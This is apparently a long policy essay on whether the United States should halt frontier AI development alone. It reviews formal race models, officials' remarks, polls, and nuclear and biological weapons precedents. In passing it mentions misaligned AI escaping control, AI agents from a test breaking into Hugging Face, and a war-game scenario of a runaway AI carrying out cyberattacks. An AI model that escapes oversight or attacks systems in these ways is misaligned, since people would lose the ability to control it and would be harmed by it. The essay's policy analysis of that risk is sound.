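The upper limit depends heavily on how much danger the race adds and on the value of *w*. If racing were no more dangerous than building alone, halting alone would not be best for any *w* below 1. With *w* = 0.3 and a 40 percent risk from building alone, halting alone becomes best once competition pushes the risk above 72 percent. With the original risks of 40 percent for building alone and 50 percent for racing, it is best whenever *w* is above about 0.71. Against a rival that is certain to race, a unilateral halt therefore makes sense if the race greatly increases the danger or if living with the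 rival's victory would be tolerable.

Some company leaders describe their situation as an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

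Katzke and Futerman argue that states are in the same position, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. That advantage would give a rival reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would also be catastrophic, and whoever controlled it at home could use it to overthrow the government that funded it.

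A state wins only if it avoids war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home. If the chances of these were 10, 40 and 10 percent, racing alone would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.49, compared with 0.6 in the table above. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a strong case that racing is worth less than its advocates think. It makes no case for halting alone, because in a trust dilemma the best reply to a rival that races is to race. *The Manhattan Trap* also takes no position on how likely a loss of control is, and its own example with 10 and 20 percent favours building.

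*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, the one-state formula leaves out a disadvantage of continuing.

### What the formal race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of the well-known models, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and halting is not an option. Each team draws a capability level at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system is safe equals the winner's safety level, so a team that chooses 0 is certain to cause a disaster if it wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The term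 1 − *e* is the *w* of the one-state formula.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.7, which corresponds to *w* = 0.3, the risk is 29 percent for two teams and 71 percent for five. Lower enmity (*e*) always makes the race safer. So does a higher *μ*, because cutting corners then matters less than capability.

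Surprisingly, the risk in this example rises from 29 to 54 percent when two teams both know everyone's capabilities. A leader that sees a close rival behind it drops its precautions to stay in front. It can take more precautions without losing its lead only when the gap is wide.

The model is more useful here if teams can drop out. If one of two teams leaves, the other has no reason to hurry and takes full precautions, so the team that left gets *w*, or 0.3. Staying in is worth 0.65 multiplied by the chance of a safe outcome. Dropping out is therefore better if the race has more than about a 54 percent chance of ending in disaster. This cutoff is lower than most of those above because a halt in this model also makes the rival careful. If China saw an American halt as a chance to overtake, it would speed up instead.

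Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add a measure of decisiveness, *m*, which determines how much a small lead helps. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state has about a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. States cut more corners in decisive races because a little extra speed raises their chance of winning much more.

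Learning about a rival's progress can make both sides reckless if it shows that the race is close, or let both relax if it shows that one side is too far ahead to catch. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is very decisive. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Moscow exaggerated its arsenal, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. In 1961, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40.

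They also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because it gets only part of the benefit from them. This describes AI better than a model in which only the winner is dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of a test, and a lab in second place can run tests like that as easily as the leader can.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it. Two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Each firm compares the percentage increase in its profits from another month of development with the chance of disaster in that month. If profits would rise by 3 percent and the chance of disaster is 2 percent, the firm continues. If the chance is 4 percent, it would stop, provided its rival did too.

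When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows that the other will see this, realize it is the only one continuing, and stop too. Halting first then doesn't mean halting alone, because a visible halt lowers *q*. The one-state formula captures this only if officials set *q* to the chance that the rival builds after seeing the halt, which may be well below the chance that it builds today.

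The result can fail if monitoring is poor. The firms may both race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival noticed. The result also fails if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a type that never stops, in which case they always race to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to the United States and China. But their two firms start level and advance at the same speed, while the real countries are months apart and neither can see inside the other's data centres.

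Roussel and colleagues come closest to addressing the question of a unilateral halt. In their model, each of two states either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. The loss from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

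They derive how large *C* must be before a state should pause even though its rival races. For two equal states that are fairly certain how to build superintelligence, their formula gives about 8.9, or a *w* of about 0.90 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. A front-runner that would win 88 percent of the time if both raced needs a *C* of only about 1.35, or a *w* of about 0.57. By their account, an American government with a strong lead could rationally pause while China raced, and a 15 percent risk could be enough to justify pausing.

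That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a state that pauses in this model can still win. It wins about 18 percent of the time against an equal rival that races, and the front-runner in the example wins 62 percent of the time. The model's pause is therefore a careful slowdown. The result supports giving up some speed while ahead, but it offers little evidence about a government that shuts its labs while the rival catches up.

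### Close races and frustrated laggards

The models differ on what would happen as China caught up. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger is greatest when the race is close. With *e* = 0.7, the leader's risk of disaster is 50 percent at a capability gap of 0.35 and 90 percent at a gap of 0.07. Roussel and colleagues also find that racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly equal. On these results, an American halt that used up most of the lead would be followed by the most dangerous part of the race.

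Stafford and colleagues' *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches the opposite conclusion for bitter rivals with a capable laggard. The laggard takes risks because it is behind, so it becomes safer when it catches up. Chinese labs are certainly capable and relations are bad, so on this model letting China close the gap would be less dangerous than it looks. The conclusions differ because a state that has caught up in this model can use a weaker version of the technology more safely or wait for a better one, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can gain speed only by giving up safety.

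*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that falling behind leads to unsafe development. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk didn't fully explain the unsafe choices, because early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. However, the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas an uncontrolled AI would threaten both sides.

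The disagreement about information is partly a matter of definition. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study what happens when rivals know each other's capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when rivals can see whether the other has stopped. A government could want more of the second kind of knowledge and less of the first, but inspectors who could confirm that a training run had stopped might also learn how good the model was.

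### Many labs, elections and disputed odds

Most of these models have two players, but the real race has several labs in each country. A halt leaves every Chinese lab free to continue, and only one of them has to succeed. If three labs each had an independent 40 percent chance of building the system, *q* would be 78 percent. On the American side, stopping one lab does little if its domestic competitors carry on with similar work, so *p* should cover only what the order would stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) adds a third option besides halting and racing, in which a leader shares some of its technology with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous part.

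The models also represent each country as having a single set of values. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, so what is rational for the party in power may not be rational for the country. Suppose the true risk is 60 percent, but half of it would materialise only after the next election. A president who ignores that half acts as if *p* were 30 percent. If the cutoff for halting is 38 percent, the president continues, even though the country would be better off with a halt.

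The largest omission is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The models mostly assume that both sides know, or at least agree on, how dangerous the technology is. Suppose half of a government's advisers think the risk is 5 percent and the other half think it is 80 percent, and the government has no reason to prefer either group. With *w* = 0.3, the average estimate of 42.5 percent favours halting if the rival is 30 percent likely to build and continuing if it is 90 percent likely.

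A government in this position could also halt briefly to find out who is right. Suppose three months of testing would settle the question, the chance of being overtaken in that time is 5 percent, and the rival is 90 percent likely to build after a long halt. The outcome is worth 0.95 if the optimists are right and the labs resume, and 0.269 if the pessimists are right and the labs stay shut. Allowing for the chance of being overtaken, the average is about 0.59, compared with 0.575 for continuing at once and 0.269 for a long halt without testing. This small advantage disappears if the tests are inconclusive. It grows when the rival is less likely to build, because keeping the labs shut is then more likely to prevent a dangerous system from being built.

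## How officials weigh misalignment against losing the lead

American officials seldom put a number on the chance of losing control of AI or on how bad a Chinese victory would be, but their public remarks imply rough estimates of both.

### What officials have said

Vice President JD Vance came closest to treating a halt as an open question. In a May 2025 interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, explaining that China might not pause too and that Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project whose outcome depends on this decision. In it, a small committee has evidence that its best model is misaligned, and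 China is about two months behind.

Vance left the first premise open and took the second and third for granted. Enslavement is about as bad as a defeat can be, so he puts *w*, the value of a rival's safe success, close to zero. Whether to halt then depends heavily on how likely China is to build the system anyway. Vance said he didn't know, so evidence about China could change his answer. He has sounded surer elsewhere. Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* reports that he told the radio host Glenn Beck that AI dominance was critical for military defence.

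*Winning the Race*, better known as the AI Action Plan, is the administration's main policy document on AI, and it doesn't weigh misalignment against losing the lead. The White House published it in July 2025. Its introduction asserts the third premise, that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem includes chips, companies and customers as well as the best model, so a pause in frontier training would damage it less than the plan's title suggests. The plan also concedes that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood. It recommends research on interpreting and controlling them, but it doesn't estimate the danger or specify a point at which development should stop.

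Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles talks with China on AI, has made the most extreme claim about the value of the lead. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said in Washington on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Taken literally, this makes a Chinese victory as bad as extinction and sets *w* at zero. A government with that view should keep building even at a high risk of catastrophe, unless it thinks China is unlikely to build. The same report suggests he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so he was probably not weighing outcomes that carefully.

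Bessent has been more balanced on other occasions. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* quotes him telling a House committee on 15 September that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had AI. The next day, he said that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. After spending twelve hours with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, he named uncontrolled agents, hackers, and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups among the main risks on which the two countries could agree, according to the Greek news site reporter.gr. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that in early October he criticised AI "alarmism" but again favoured safe development and more cooperation with China. Bessent evidently thinks that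 loss of control is possible, but he did not compare it with the danger of a Chinese lead in any of these remarks.

Speaker Johnson relied on the second premise. On 13 September, he predicted that "China will overlap us" if the government regulates AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also urged Congress to resist an "emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He implied that the danger was modest when he said, according to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*, that nobody needed to panic and that the country should handle AI as it had handled earlier technologies.

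Two days later Johnson added that the companies could choose to slow down without the government telling them to, the Greek site insider.gr reports. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument. If all the American labs slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much ground as under a law with the same effect. Johnson may have assumed that companies would slow less than Congress would make them, or that they could speed up again sooner. He may also have been thinking about who would be responsible.

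President Trump gave his fullest answer on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 8 November. Douthat, again the interviewer, told him that AI executives themselves spoke of a 10 percent chance that the technology would destroy humanity. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that Trump replied that China would have AI anyway and that the risk was smaller than people claimed. Without AI, he said, the United States would be at "an unbelievable disadvantage", a remark that Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* also quotes. The Indian Express reports that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position".

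Trump asserted the first three premises and supported the fourth by describing the chance of catastrophe as small. But Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) also quotes him as saying China is "one year behind us". If he is right, a three-month halt would leave the United States about nine months ahead even if Chinese labs continued at full speed. His own estimate therefore contradicts the second premise for a short halt.

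He didn't need to dismiss the 10 percent figure either. At that level of risk, continuing beats halting in every row of the previous section's first payoff table. An official who fears China could accept the executives' estimate and still refuse a long halt.

To support his claim that the risk "can be managed", Trump said the Justice Department had told the head of a big AI company to get ready for jail, and that the man then changed his ways. SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“*, a Czech report, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed this. Even if it happened, it bears mainly on misuse and carelessness, because the threat of prosecution can make an executive more careful but can't deter an AI system that has escaped.

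These remarks rest on a more careful version of the first premise. Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, report that Trump and his advisers think China might respond to American restraint by promising to hold back too, then breaking the promise and using the time to get ahead. On this view, even a Chinese agreement to stop would not make a halt safe.

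The Biden administration also wanted to stay ahead. Ezra Klein's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) describes how Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, worked on policies meant to keep the United States ahead of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave weight to both dangers in an interview with PBS. He called the stakes of the race incredibly high and concluded that the country must invest in computing power and talent, and must also talk to China so that the technology doesn't get away from both of them. Neither man's position amounts to support for stopping alone.

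### What the government has done

Officials' actions can show how much they care about a lead when their words are meant for an audience. Kelly and Feng point out that Trump has reversed decisions that would have limited sales to China of the advanced chips its labs need to catch up. If a Chinese victory would really be catastrophic, the profits from those sales would be a poor reason to make it more likely. Either officials think the sales don't help China much, or they consider a Chinese lead less catastrophic than they say in public.

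The government's strongest action against an American lab was the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department cited national security in barring foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic then switched them off for everyone. Accounts differ because each cut off access, so Kahn's headline that Anthropic disabled the models and Anthropic's statement that it acted on a government directive are both accurate.

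Export controls would be an odd remedy for misalignment, because a system that might escape is dangerous whatever the nationality of its users. The order restricted access but not development, so it is a poor precedent for a halt. It does show that officials would accept an absolute loss to keep a capability from others, since American customers lost two models for eighteen days so that foreigners would not have them. The department may not have expected Anthropic to cut off everyone, in which case the loss was partly accidental.

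The White House Accord of 29 September shows which safety measures the administration finds easy to support. Trump and six large AI companies agreed on voluntary standards, including independent audits of whether AI systems work as intended, according to International Business Times UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). SMARTmania points out that the accord sets no consequences for a breach. An audit takes little time compared with a halt, so it hardly threatens the lead. But if an auditor found a model misaligned, the voluntary accord would not force the company to stop training it.

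### Why the two dangers get unequal weight

Officials can put numbers on a rival's progress. In September, three security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation and put the number of tokens extracted in the billions. Sacks estimated the lead at six to nine months, while Trump put it at a year. These estimates of the lead differ, but an official can repeat either one in a hearing.

Experts disagree about the risk from misalignment. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and more than a third gave 10 percent or higher. In a forecasting tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38 percent among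 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but their estimates barely changed.

Experts do disagree about the danger, but the idea that their disagreement leads officials to discount it is conjecture, and one well-known finding suggests the opposite. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people usually prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. An official with this preference would fear misalignment more because nobody can measure the risk. Disagreement among experts may work differently from plain ignorance, though, since it lets an official choose the estimate that fits the policy. When Douthat cited 10 percent, Trump could answer that the risk was not as real as that, and he could have found experts to support him.

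Government agencies are also better equipped to watch China than to watch for misalignment. The American intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* for 2025 judged that China wanted to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The AI Action Plan told the agencies to collect more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The closest equivalent for misalignment is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in June 2025. It tests models for dangerous abilities, but it also measures how far Chinese models lag behind.

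This seems likely to affect what a president hears, because an office that exists to follow China will report on China every week. No study has isolated the effect on AI policy, and the imbalance may be shrinking. Bessent told the House committee that federal agencies had examined AI models for more than five months and were sharing what they learned through a clearinghouse called Project Gold Eagle. But the project covers cybersecurity, and repairing a bank's software protects it from Chinese hackers as well as from stray AI agents.

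Officials may care most about blame. If the government stops a lab and China overtakes, voters can see who gave the order, but they can't see a catastrophe that the halt prevented. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found a similar pattern in American elections. Voters rewarded presidents for relief spending after disasters but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Falling behind a rival, by contrast, makes a good campaign issue. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the supposed Soviet lead in missiles.

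Officials can also pass on the blame for an AI accident more easily than the blame for a lost lead. Reporters questioned Trump, Johnson and several AI executives after a lunch on the day of the accord. The first question in the transcript, published as Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), was who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. Bessent had already said, when asked about Trump's opposition to stricter oversight, that people were responsible, not AI, and that the companies had to own up to it. A government that ordered a halt could not hold the companies responsible for a Chinese lead. This evidence supports only an inference about what officials privately think.

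A less flattering explanation for Trump's opposition to a halt is economic. Kelly and Feng write that he hears the views of Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, and Sacks, a technology investor who dismisses the warnings as doomerism. They also mention about $1 trillion of data-centre investment in a single fiscal year, which helps support the American economy. A president who wanted that investment to continue would oppose a halt even if China had no AI labs, and he could defend his position better by citing the danger from China than by citing the stock market. It is unclear from Trump's public remarks which reason came first, but the chip sales fit the economic explanation better.

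### Exercises and surveys

Tabletop exercises make players take decisions and deal with the results, whereas interviews only record what officials say they would do. In Intelligence Rising, one of the best-known exercises about AI, teams play the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies, and choose over several rounds what to research, what to deploy and whom to make deals with. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. Racing repeatedly destabilised the game world, and players often reached international agreements but then struggled to make them hold. An earlier account of the game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), concluded that good endings almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

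These results count against the idea that anyone in power would simply race, but they are weak evidence about real governments. The designers wrote rules under which careless development can end in disaster, so the finding that races are dangerous partly follows from the rules. The lessons also come from facilitators' observations, without a comparison group. And the players, who have included students, researchers, and people from government and industry, didn't have to face voters afterwards.

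RAND, a research institute that has long run war games for the US government, has also run exercises about artificial general intelligence. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes one in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers during destructive cyberattacks on the United States. They don't know at first whether a foreign state, a human group or an AI system acting by itself is responsible. They might threaten a foreign state with retaliation, but threats would achieve nothing against a runaway AI system, and stopping it could require China's help.

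The scenario starts after people have lost control of an AI, so it can't show whether officials would stop a lab beforehand. It does suggest how officials in a real crisis might come to think mostly about the rival. China would be an obvious suspect until investigators proved that an AI had acted alone, and officials would have plans for dealing with China.

*AI 2027* also grew out of exercises. The AI Futures Project held about 25 of them before publishing the scenario, which has one ending where the committee races and another where it slows down. The two endings describe the choice well, but they aren't evidence of how often real officials would choose each option.

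Officials have answered easier questions in surveys. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported federal oversight of AI, and Republicans shifted towards majority support between the two waves. But local officials don't have to deal with China, and a general question about oversight doesn't mention what the country might lose by it. Neither the surveys nor the games come close to testing how a cabinet secretary would respond to a frightening test result and an intelligence report that China is six months behind.

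### Congress and the public

Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November 2026, so Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) notes that they will gain new powers over budgets, hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas could matter before any law does, because a committee can use them to demand a lab's internal safety results without the president's consent. This would help officials, who have too little information about misalignment, but it wouldn't settle what the results mean.

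A law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He told Douthat that he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety, but when Douthat asked him to name one subject for cooperation, he chose immigration. According to enikos.gr, he threatened on 20 November to veto Democratic bills, but he did not link the threat to AI. The commentator Bill O'Reilly said in December that he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a law regulating AI.

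The proposals before the new Congress are narrower than a national halt. Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and limits on developing or deploying advanced models that fail safety requirements. Like the bipartisan Homeland Security bill, these measures could stop one lab's model while its American competitors carried on, so the country would lose little of its lead. Former President Obama has urged Democrats to prepare plans for governing AI, but a Democratic majority would not necessarily support a unilateral halt. Sullivan and Buchanan are also Democrats, and both put a high value on staying ahead.

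The writer Sebastian Mallaby says American policymakers face a "trilemma" because they want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and these aims conflict. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it, International Business Times UK reports. About eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be an important government priority. The question about speed didn't mention China, so these figures don't show what people would give up for a slower pace.

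Americans have also favoured caution when pollsters mentioned a drawback. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that focuses on competition with China, asked about rules for AI safety and data security. Eighty percent of adults wanted to keep such rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible. The question mentioned slower development but not the possibility of losing to a rival.

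A 2024 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, addressed the relative-gains argument more directly. *Time* magazine reported it under the headline *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China*. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. However, the careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a respondent who feared China could choose it without accepting a Chinese lead.

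A better question would describe a six-month halt, state the chance that China would be ahead at the end of it, and ask whether the reduction in risk was worth that chance. Even then, people might answer differently after China had taken the lead, and the later answer is the one an elected official has to worry about.

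## What happened when states stopped weapons work first

An official who rejects a halt is predicting how a rival would respond and how much that response would hurt. American and Soviet leaders made the same kind of prediction about nuclear and biological weapons. In the first of the five cases here, the United States considered not building a weapon but decided to build it. In the other four, at least one government stopped or withdrew something before reaching an agreement with the other side.

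### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present advised against an all-out effort.

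Six of them wanted the United States to commit never to build the bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb about as well with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb of its own. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could be sure of a design without testing it and the United States could probably detect a test from a distance.

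Neither group proposed to stop all nuclear weapons work. The committee wanted more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield, and it supported research on "boosters", atomic bombs with a little fusion fuel added. But its majority wanted to give up the hydrogen bomb entirely. Oppenheimer conceded at his 1954 security hearing that the majority's statement had opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort, according to testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

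The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and they thought American restraint would not prevent this. Secretary of State Dean Acheson couldn't see why an American example would persuade Stalin to hold back. McGeorge Bundy, who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, found in a 1982 essay on the decision for The New York Review of Books that the scientists never gave a solid reason why it would. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice.

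Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build the hydrogen bomb, not whether it would if the United States offered to hold back. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, but regrets that nobody showed him another. The United States could have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had in mind. Such a ban would have allowed theoretical work to continue, and neither country would have needed inspectors on the other's territory.

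The Soviet Union had already started. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), the weapons physicist German Goncharov used Soviet documents to trace the first government order for work on a hydrogen bomb to 10 June 1948, more than a year before the American debate. Three months before that order, the spy Klaus Fuchs had handed over details of the American research, which Soviet leaders took as evidence that the United States might be making major advances. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as either a trick or foolishness, and carried on in both cases.

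American work nonetheless sped up the Soviet programme. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* records that a committee in Moscow discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's order. By the end of February, the Soviet government had set a timetable for building it. The United States tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviet Union followed in August 1953 with a much smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. After an even larger American test in March 1954, Soviet scientists concluded that a much better design must exist and found its main principle within weeks. They tested a bomb of that type in November 1955, three years after the Americans.

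In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to estimate what the United States would have lost by following its advisers. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and still tests its full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The United States, alarmed by the smaller Soviet test of August 1953, starts a crash programme and tests its own between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because either country needed several years to build a large number of weapons after a first test. In the case York thought most likely, the United States still tests first. Without the 1952 American test to spur them, Soviet scientists don't test a full hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958, after a later American test has shown them that a better design exists.

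York wrote before the Soviet documents became public. The documents support his view that American tests spurred the Soviet programme, but they also show that Soviet scientists were looking for a two-stage design (the better type) in 1952, before the first big American test. The scientists might have found it on time without help. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but objects that a president who had chosen to stay out would have suffered terrible political damage at home after an apparent Soviet breakthrough. Staying out was probably a greater risk for Truman than for the United States.

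### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The army then destroyed its stocks.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind. Jonathan Tucker explains in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) why they lost the argument. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, so they were of little use on a battlefield. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. In public he also warned that biological weapons could have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

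The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned the weapons but required no inspections. It then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, estimated that the programme employed over 60,000 people at its peak. He wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon, and assumed that the Americans had only hidden their work better. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret American programme.

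In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak from the plant, but they had little idea of the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

The Soviet Union continued its germ weapons work despite the American example and a treaty banning it. This is the best historical evidence for the premise that a rival will continue. Yet the damage to the United States was limited. It was poorly prepared to treat the Soviet germs, but keeping its own germ weapons would not have helped it treat infected people, and its nuclear weapons still gave Soviet leaders a strong reason not to attack. The United States also saved some money and helped to establish a rule against germ weapons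 that most countries have kept. It is impossible to say how many of them would otherwise have built such weapons.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–63

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain finished their own tests before stopping, and the Soviet Union resumed in the meantime. By early November all three had stopped, without a treaty, while their diplomats negotiated one in Geneva.

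American officials mainly feared secret underground tests. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive particles that other countries can collect, but seismologists could easily mistake a small underground explosion for an earthquake. The weapons laboratories also worried that good scientists would leave if they had nothing to test. Los Alamos secretly continued experiments that released only tiny amounts of nuclear energy, on the view that these were too small to count as tests.

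The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, announcing at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. It began the next day or so and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. On 30 October it exploded Tsar Bomba, which the Nuclear Museum describes as the most powerful nuclear weapon ever tested. A programme on this scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while diplomats were still negotiating. The United States carried out an underground test within about two weeks, but it needed until April 1962 to begin a new series of atmospheric tests.

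Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should "never … offer again an uninspected moratorium". The Soviet Union had been better prepared to resume atmospheric testing and had gained a head start of several months, although the US arsenal was still much larger. During the moratorium, both countries had also gone almost three years without adding to the fallout.

Fifteen months later Kennedy made a very similar offer. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and he announced new talks in Moscow. The danger of being caught unprepared again remained, but a pledge limited to the atmosphere avoided the problem of hidden underground tests, on which the two sides had deadlocked. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States had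 wanted seven.

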